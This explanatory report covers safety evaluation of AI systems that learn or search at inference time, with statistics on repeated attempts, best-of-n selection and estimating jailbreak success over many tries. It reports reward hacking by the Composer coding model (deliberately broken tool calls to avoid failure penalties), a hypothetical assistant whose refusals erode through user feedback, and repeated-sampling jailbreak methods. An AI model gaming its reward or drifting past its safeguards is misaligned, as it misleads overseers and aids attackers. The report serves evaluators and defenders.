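# Safety evaluation of AI systems that learn or search at inference time

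## Why a test of a fixed model may not describe the deployed system

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside body such as a government institute, runs on an AI model shortly before release to help the developer decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. The model tested (the release candidate) is usually a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. For many products, it is doubtful that the results will still hold once the public is using the model. Evaluators generally assume they will and treat the weights as final, but at inference time, when the model is in use rather than in training, a system may try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, work for days on one task, or write notes and read them back a week later. In some cases its weights keep changing.

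The tests take a few standard forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so that evaluators can compare models. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and they can adapt their attacks to the model. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has particular knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such results. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

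Anthropic recently tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 and judged that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic then released the general-use version, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

Some tests measure capability and others measure propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write malware but refuse almost every time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that proof of an ability is weak evidence about when a system will use it.

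Ability and propensity also affect success differently. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write the chance that a system of ability $c$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ as $\sigma(a(c-b))$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets its steepness. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity at level $t$, they multiply two such curves, $\sigma(a(t-l))\,\sigma(a(u-t))$, and rescale the product to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when $t$ lies between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. In their example, a system chooses between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option has the highest average payoff (15 dollars), and a system can miss it by being too reckless or too timid.

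Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to raise or lower the propensities of models from six families without changing the weights. They could measure the shift, and the levels they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. A propensity therefore depends at least partly on the text around the question as well as on the weights, so a measurement taken at release may not hold when that text changes.

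### What the tests estimate

Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ in response to input $x$. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the test inputs come, and let $h(x,y)$ equal 1 when the grader counts the output as the behaviour of interest (a correct answer, say, or working instructions for a weapon) and 0 otherwise. The evaluation estimates

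$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\Pr_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(h(x,y)=1\big)\Big].$$

$R$ is the probability that the model's answer to a randomly chosen test input shows the behaviour. The fraction of such answers observed over the test set is the estimate of $R$.

What $D$ is can be somewhat ambiguous even for a model that never changes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only a sample of that population. According to NIST's *New Report* on that work, two models may differ significantly on the test questions but not on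 the wider population. Safety evaluators nearly always want to know generalized accuracy, because attackers may use questions that aren't in the test.

The notation $p_\theta$ also makes $R$ look like a property of the weights alone. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a harm rate depends on the model and on four other things: the procedure for drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the evaluator samples answers. Changing any of these four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. According to Kaur, evaluators can infer behaviour in deployment from behaviour in a test only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs represent those of deployment, and a pass reflects an underlying safety property that extends beyond the test items.

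Even the simplest benchmark involves an inference procedure, meaning everything an evaluator or a product does with a model to get an answer. The simplest procedure takes one sample per question, with a cap on length and no tools. A deployed product may do much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who knew only the model's weights could not predict how either product would respond to a request for help with a pathogen.

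### From frozen models to models that keep learning

A deployed system can depart from the tested one in several ways, which differ mainly in what the system carries over from one query to the next. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts systems on this basis into a frozen level and three levels of continual learning. It describes a system after turn $t$ of session $s$ by an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which can include the conversation so far, stored notes and the weights themselves. The system draws its output for a query $x$ from $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, so the same query can get different answers in different states.

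In a frozen system, the state never changes. For example, an email filter is frozen if it sends each message to a language model separately and keeps nothing afterwards, so how it handles one message has no effect on how it handles later ones.

An in-context system accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session ends. For example, if a user tells a chatbot to give shorter answers, the instruction stays in the context window (the text the model can take in at once) and affects later replies until the chat closes.

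A storage-based system also keeps its weights fixed, but it can write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. A chatbot's memory feature works this way, so a user who mentions a nut allergy in March may get nut-free recipes in June.

In a parameter-based system, experience after release makes lasting changes to the system's own parameters, typically its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such weight changes as mostly confined to research, and they don't count one-off fine-tuning by users or ordinary new versions from a developer. Composer, a coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, is a borderline case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the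 weights and runs the new version through its test suites. If the company finds no significant regressions, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but successive versions learn from deployment, so a programmer may be working with different weights later the same day.

The scheme of Pacchiardi and colleagues does not include search, but search still changes what a system does. Suppose a product samples a hundred candidate programs, runs them all and returns one that works. Under the scheme, this product counts as frozen because its state is the same before and after. Yet its answers follow a different distribution from those of a single sample. An evaluator therefore has to know both what a system carries forward and what it computes before each answer.

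### When ordinary testing still applies

It would be easy to conclude that a system which adapts at inference time is beyond the reach of ordinary testing. That is too quick. Take a system that does something elaborate with each query. It might sample and discard many drafts, or write itself notes, or even update its weights on the question before answering (researchers call this test-time training). Then suppose that it restores everything to the starting state before the next query arrives. Call the whole package $A$: weights, procedure and budget together. Its output is some fixed function of the input and of fresh random numbers,

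$$y = f_A(x, r),$$

and this defines a distribution $q_A(y \mid x)$ that is the same on the thousandth query as on the first. From the outside, $q_A$ is the same kind of object as $p_\theta$. The evaluator can treat the package as a sealed box and test the box.

The usual statistics also apply, because they require only independent trials with a constant rate of misbehavior. Kaur calculates that if a system misbehaves on 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 299 independent trials is less than 5%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the system produces its answers, so under those conditions it holds even if the system rewrites its weights on every query.

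So learning alone does not invalidate the test, provided that the evaluator ran the same system that users get, there is only one such system, and it really does reset. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refused its evaluators' requests for malware, and they found that it had only limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. The essay uses CodeBot to discuss weight updates, but the same example also shows how each of these conditions can fail.

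#### The test leaves the procedure out

Suppose the evaluators took one answer per request and found that CodeBot produced a working exploit 1% of the time. The shipped product makes a hundred attempts, runs each in a sandbox and returns one that succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The evaluators' 1% was a good estimate for $p_\theta$, but customers receive the result of the whole search. This failure is the easiest to repair, at least in principle, because the evaluators can run the product's own procedure, though each request then takes a hundred attempts instead of one.

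#### The user controls the budget or the data

Suppose a customer can choose how many attempts CodeBot makes and how long it works, and can give it a folder of code to learn from. The single distribution $q_A$ then becomes a family of distributions, one for each budget $B$ and body of data $S$, and a test at one setting describes only one of them. Budgets can be put in order. If extra attempts never make an exploit less likely, a test at the largest budget the product allows also covers the smaller ones. This works for capability, but there is no general reason to expect a propensity, such as the tendency to refuse, to move in only one direction as the budget grows. Data has no such order. A folder of accounting software and a folder of working exploits are both legitimate settings, and there is no "largest" folder for an evaluator to test. When developers publish the weights, people can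 run the model on their own machines, so the budget has no upper limit either.

#### State persists between queries

Finally, suppose CodeBot keeps what it learns. The Oxford Martin essay describes how its refusals might then erode. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot's weights change according to what satisfies users, it will learn that someone who pushes back is usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. The evaluators' finding was true of the original weights, which CodeBot no longer uses.

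The scenario is hypothetical, and the January 2026 essay described continual learning at scale as some way off for the most advanced models. But the same mechanism has already affected less dangerous behaviour in Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that the training process originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Without intervention, its rate of editing would have dropped sharply. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. These are a company's accounts of its own product, and they concern usefulness more than safety, but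 they show live feedback shifting a model's tendencies in a direction nobody chose.

Where a change is stored affects how easily it can be undone. If CodeBot's memory file contains the line "this user is an authorised penetration tester", someone can find the line and delete it. The Oxford Martin essay points out that nobody yet has a reliable way to find and remove a pattern spread through the weights.

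As long as the weights stay fixed, a conversation history or a memory file is just more input, so a system with persistent state is still a fixed random function of the history and the question together. For in-context learning, the state resets when the session ends, so an evaluator can count a whole session as one trial. With stored memory, the evaluator needs a representative sample of histories. These may run to months, and the system helps to write them, since its earlier answers influence what the user asks next. This makes it hard to meet Kaur's requirement that test inputs represent those of deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the path of such changes directly, instead of running a single test at release.

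The more obvious remedy is to test again whenever the system changes. Cursor can do this because all its users share one model, the model changes at known times, and the test suites are quick enough to fit into a five-hour cycle. Safety evaluations generally take much longer. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers current methods too expensive to run continually, and adds that a model that learns from its tests may overfit them. If each user has a separate memory, there are also as many systems to test as there are users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes significant model updates, new tools, longer context windows and new outside methods for drawing out capabilities among its reasons to retest. Somebody could notice and report each of these events, but a memory file that grows by a few lines a day would not count as any of them.

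## Repeated attempts and selection of the best answer

The simplest way to get better results from a frozen model is to repeat the request. A language model draws each token at random, so a second attempt at a task usually gives a different answer, and a model that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth.

### One task, many attempts

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

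$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Researchers who study attacks call the same idea the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer at least once in N attempts.

A cruder bound is $\text{pass@}k \le kp$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. This holds even if the attempts are not independent. The bound is nearly exact for rare behaviours, so if a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts, about 1% of users who try 100 times will see it. In the CodeBot example, with $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, the behaviour is common enough to make the bound useless, since it gives 100% when the true figure was 63%.

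Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repetition can go. They counted a problem as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. To estimate pass@k, they drew $N$ answers per problem, counted the $C$ correct ones and computed

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one, so the formula uses every sample instead of just the first $k$. The models are weak by today's standards, but the gains were large.

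| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time scored 43%, so a test that gave each system one attempt would have ranked it far above DeepSeek's model. But repeated attempts don't always help. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

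### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues also found that, on most tasks, the negative logarithm of the average success rate was close to a power law in the number of attempts $k$, $-\log(\text{success}) \approx ak^{-b}$. When success is near 100%, the left side is roughly the failure rate, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same factor. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found the same pattern for repeated attempts to get models to answer harmful requests.

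This is odd because the formula for a single task predicts a much faster decline. The probability that all $k$ attempts at a task fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. If $p$ is one half, ten attempts leave a failure rate of about 0.1%, and twenty leave about one in a million. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data from both studies and confirmed that failure fell exponentially on each mathematics problem and each harmful request, and that only the average over them followed a power law.

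Their explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Let $f(p)$ be the density of single-attempt success rates across the tasks in a benchmark. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

By then the model has almost certainly solved every task with $p$ well above $1/k$. The failures that remain come mostly from tasks with $p$ below about $1/k$, so the average failure rate depends on how many of those there are. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if $f(p) \approx Cp^{b-1}$ near zero, for some $b > 0$, then for large $k$

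$$-\log(\text{average success}) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is just a constant here. (For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, and integrating $Cp^{b-1}e^{-kp}$ gives the right-hand side.) They also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions: a power law in $k$ requires a power-law tail of very hard tasks. The easiest case to check is a benchmark whose success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then exactly $1/(k+1)$, or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

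Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception in the jailbreaking data. Its attack success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every harmful request had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of requests with success rates near zero. If the lowest success rate per attempt is $p_{\min}$, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is at most $(1-p_{\min})^k$, so it again falls exponentially.

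So the power law depends on the test set as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that such tails are common because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to clean power laws. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, so if every request can succeed, the curve must eventually become exponential. This fits with *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which disputes that attack success follows a clean power law and argues that a reported switch to exponential behaviour is due to the finite size of the datasets.

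The exponent can also vary between models. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with different amounts of compute and found a roughly power-law relationship between success on a coding benchmark and the number of attempts, with a steeper slope for models trained with more compute. Comparing models on a single attempt would miss the extra benefit that these models get from repetition.

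The spread in difficulty also means that an evaluator can't put an average success rate into the formula for one task. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. If every request has a 1% chance, 63% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the figure stays at 1% however many attempts are made. Every other distribution with the same average gives a figure between 1% and 63% after 100 attempts.

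### Finding a good answer and recognising it

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Most products return only one answer, so the gain from repeated attempts depends on how well they can select a correct one. Selection is easy for formal proofs, because a proof checker can test every candidate. Programs often come with unit tests, but many other tasks have no automatic verifier.

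Brown and colleagues measured the difference on MATH. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They then tried to select the correct answer by majority vote and with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%. Voting stalls because a correct answer that appears five times in 10,000 samples will never win. The reward model's failure is more surprising, because the correct answers often came with sound reasoning that a better verifier could detect. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier problems and found that over 90% were sound.

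Automatic tests also sometimes give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

How much repeated attempts matter for safety depends on the type of harm. Someone who asks for a software exploit can run each candidate, so pass@k is a fair estimate of what they can get. Checking answers about how to make a pathogen would require a laboratory. A hundred protocols of which only one works may be of little use to a novice, even though they would count as a success on a test.

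The evaluator's grader can also introduce errors. If a classifier wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers. Hughes and colleagues mention false positives as a reason to be careful about their own curves at large N.

### How far selection can move a model

The standard method of selection is best-of-n, which draws $n$ answers, scores each with a reward model or other verifier, and returns the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of answers by only a limited amount.

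The most useful limit, which follows from the bound in the first part of this section, is that best-of-n can make any behaviour at most $n$ times as likely as in a single draw. The returned answer must be one of the $n$ draws, so a behaviour with probability $p$ on each draw appears in the output with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n \le np$. This holds however the answers are scored, even if the selector is malicious. It also holds on average over inputs, so if the single-attempt rate on a test distribution is $R$, the rate after selection is at most $nR$.

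Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, when no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns answer $y$ with probability exactly $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$. $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The probability of drawing $y$ in a single attempt is $F(y) - F^-(y)$, and the difference between the $n$th powers is at most $n$ times as large, so best-of-n makes $y$ at most $n$ times as likely.

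A second limit concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. Since that ratio is at most $n$, the divergence is at most $\log n$. A sharper bound is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from ranking single answers by score and letting $u$ be the quantile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Many papers treated this as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit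 as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice.

At $n=100$ the bound on the divergence is about 3.6. A value this small doesn't rule out a large increase in rare behaviours, because the divergence is an average. A behaviour could go from one in a million to one in 10,000 and hardly affect it.

The $n$-fold cap also applies only to a single selection. An agent that chooses among $n$ candidates at each of $T$ steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to $n^T$ times as likely, and for a long task that bound is too large to be useful.

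### When the score is wrong

In best-of-n, the answer with the highest score may be very good, or the reward model may badly overrate it. A larger $n$ gives more chances to find an overrated answer. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as the point where more selection keeps raising the score while true quality falls. This can happen even if the model's weights don't change and the model isn't trying to fool anything.

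The $n$-fold cap shows how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples from the model. Selection can make the worst-scored answers at most $n$ times as common, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.5 at $n=100$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n's shortfall from a good reference policy is at most roughly

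$$\frac{\text{constant}}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because of errors in the score. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. They also observed this effect on grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with $n$ and then fell.

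Whether quality falls in a given system depends on the top of the score distribution. At $n=64$, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. With Gaussian noise, quality keeps improving as $n$ grows, because an extreme score is good evidence of a good answer. With heavy-tailed noise, an extreme score is more likely to be a large error, and quality eventually drops back to that of a random answer. If the noise is largest for bad answers, selection can end up worse than choosing at random.

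In practice, they found this in only 6 of 65 combinations of task and reward model. All six were in code generation, and in those cases the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. One reward model did best with two samples and was 5.9 percentage points worse with 32. With three others, selecting from even two samples gave worse results than taking a single one. These results are reassuring for most tasks, but the pools held only 32 answers per problem, and an error confined to the top 0.1% of scores would hardly show up until $n$ approached 1,000.

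As the number of samples grows, the quality of the selected answer can change direction more than once, so an evaluator who sees it fall cannot rule out a later recovery. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that quality changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, but this is too strong. Suppose the correct answers are exactly those that score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th. Accuracy is then 49% with one sample, 90% with 10, under 6% with 500 and almost 100% with 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that quality changes direction no more often as samples are added than it does as the score rises, and they warn against extrapolating beyond the number of samples tested.

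The most direct evidence on safety comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 candidate actions at a time in simulated tasks, some near human hands. A simulator predicted each candidate's outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the simulator's predictions. Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5% with an accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with a faulty one.

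On average, more search still helped a little, but it did harm in some groups of tasks. In one group, violations rose from 10% to 18% and safe completions fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. The rise in violations amounts to only four in 50 runs, and the researchers picked out this group because it showed the effect. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers reran the selection on saved sets of candidates and allowed only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe actions chosen still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because the filter relied on the same faulty predictions and could not catch them.

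Several groups have proposed alternatives to taking the answer with the top score. Khalaf and colleagues select at random with a preference for high scores, and tune the strength of that preference on examples where they know the true quality. Huang and colleagues also select at random, but limit how much more likely any answer can become, whatever the value of $n$. They prove that the method's performance never falls below a fixed level as $n$ grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unusual answers, and reports steady improvement where the performance of ordinary best-of-n rises and falls. Such methods may be too cautious, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes about its own provably safe variant. In the robot experiments, softer selection gave modest gains, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

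### What a single-attempt score says about a system that samples

Suppose a model misbehaves on some input with probability $p$ per attempt, and a product draws $n$ independent answers from it and returns one. If the selector picks a bad answer whenever there is one, the product misbehaves with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If it picks a good answer whenever there is one, the product misbehaves only when all $n$ answers are bad, which has probability $p^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=100$, the probability can be anywhere from practically zero to 63%, and the single-attempt score can't narrow that range because the result depends on the selector.

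The single-attempt misbehaviour rate R still gives a ceiling of $nR$ on the product's rate, provided that the number of attempts $n$ is limited, which it is not for an attacker who can retry forever. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a best-of-100 product misbehaves on less than 1% of inputs can, by Kaur's calculation, run the whole product on 299 inputs and see no misbehaviour, which takes 29,900 samples. Alternatively, the evaluator can show that the model's single-attempt rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 single attempts on separate inputs with no misbehaviour. The second test takes almost the same number of samples and covers every possible selector, not only the one in the product, but it is much harder to pass. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly fail it, even if the product's selector would have rejected nearly all of the bad answers.

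## Estimating large numbers of attempts from a small test

An attacker can usually make far more attempts than an evaluator can test, so evaluators have to extrapolate. How far they can extrapolate depends on what they assume about the requests, the attacker and the model.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same harmful request 1,000 times and never gets a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent and each has probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The evaluator can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving

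$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

gives $p \approx 0.3\%$. For $n$ clean trials the limit is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$.

Even with an upper limit of 0.3%, a harmful answer could be very likely over many attempts. At that rate, the next 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. The test doesn't rule this out, because a system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing 1,000 clean trials. But the 95% figure applies only if the true rate is at the limit. An evaluator who considered every value of $p$ equally likely before the test would now put the chance of at least one harmful answer in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%.

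In general, $n$ clean trials leave open a chance of up to $1-0.05^{m/n}$ of at least one harmful answer in $m$ further attempts. To get this below 1% for 1,000 attempts, the evaluator needs

$$n > 1000 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298{,}000$$

clean trials. That amounts to showing that the model is safe on 99.999% of attempts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that tight bounds on such rare failures take a prohibitive amount of sampling.

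These trials all repeat one request. Safety tests more often try each of many requests once, and 1,000 clean results then put the same 0.3% upper limit on the average success rate for requests of that kind. This is enough to predict what happens when 1,000 users each send a different request once, but it is much less useful for one user who keeps trying. That user's chances depend on how success rates vary across requests, which an evaluator can find out only by repeating requests.

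### Fitting the spread of success rates

The test can use far fewer attempts than the attack if the evaluator assumes how success rates are distributed across requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the success rate per attempt, $\theta$, follows a Beta distribution across requests, with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means more requests with rates near 0, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer with rates near 1. The average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

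The evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes. Averaged over the possible values of $\theta$, the probability of $k$ successes is

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The product of these probabilities over all the requests is the likelihood, and a standard optimiser finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise it.

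The simpler method of taking $k/n$ as each request's true rate can miss requests that rarely succeed. A request with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. Its estimated rate would then be zero, even though it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The likelihood avoids this mistake because it treats a count of zero as evidence that the rate is low, but not necessarily zero.

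Once the evaluator has $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$, which works out as

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

For large $N$ this simplifies to

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

This is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to a tail of very hard requests, with $\alpha$ as the exponent.

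Feng and colleagues use $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in their simulations. With these values, a single attempt succeeds on $0.4/4.4$, or about 9%, of requests, and the exact formula gives 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. The approximation, whose constant $\Gamma(4.4)/\Gamma(4)$ is about 1.69, gives 73% and 89%, but it gives a negative number at $N=1$, so it is no use for very small $N$. If every request had the same 9% success rate, practically all of them would succeed within 100 attempts.

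Attack success approaches 100% more slowly when $\alpha$ is small. Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point, but their formula and data both show this pattern. They attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with adversarial suffixes written by a trained program and with random changes to letters and capitalisation. The fitted average success rate for a single attempt was about 27% for the suffixes ($\alpha=0.16$) and 15% for the random changes ($\alpha=0.37$). By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for the suffixes. An evaluator who compared the attacks on a single attempt would therefore have misjudged which one succeeds more often over many attempts.

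Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version of the estimate. Dividing the large-$N$ formula for $N$ attempts by the same formula for $n$ attempts cancels the constant and leaves

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The test measures ASR@$n$ directly, so only $\alpha$ has to come from the fit. In the example, all 100 attempts fail for 26% of requests. Ten times as many attempts multiply that share by $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.4, so it falls to just over 10% after 1,000 attempts.

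### How accurate the estimates are

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using every combination of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true figures and then gave the estimator only 100 of them. Its predictions of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table do average 1.66, as the abstract states.)

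Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which is the unsafe direction, and two were too high. The worst error was for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. In the others, Feng and colleagues found borderline results or too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. The predictions were still reasonably accurate in those cases, but they covered only ten times as many attempts as the test. For larger numbers of attempts, the estimate depends increasingly on requests that the test can't distinguish. A request that can never succeed and one that succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly both have no successes in 100 attempts, but after 100,000 attempts the second has a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once.

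An ordinary Beta distribution implies that every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which a fraction $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable, so ASR@$N$ levels off at $1-\pi$. This version is probably more realistic for systems with hard filters, but a small test gives little information about $\pi$.

### Where to spend a limited number of attempts

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of fit to predict success on mathematics and programming problems as well as attacks. They also explain why a more common method works badly. That method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate (or of its negative logarithm) against the logarithm of $k$, then extends the line to larger $k$. The points for different values of $k$ all come from the same samples, so they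 are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only at values of $k$ larger than those tested. On real data, the method often predicted success rates above 100%.

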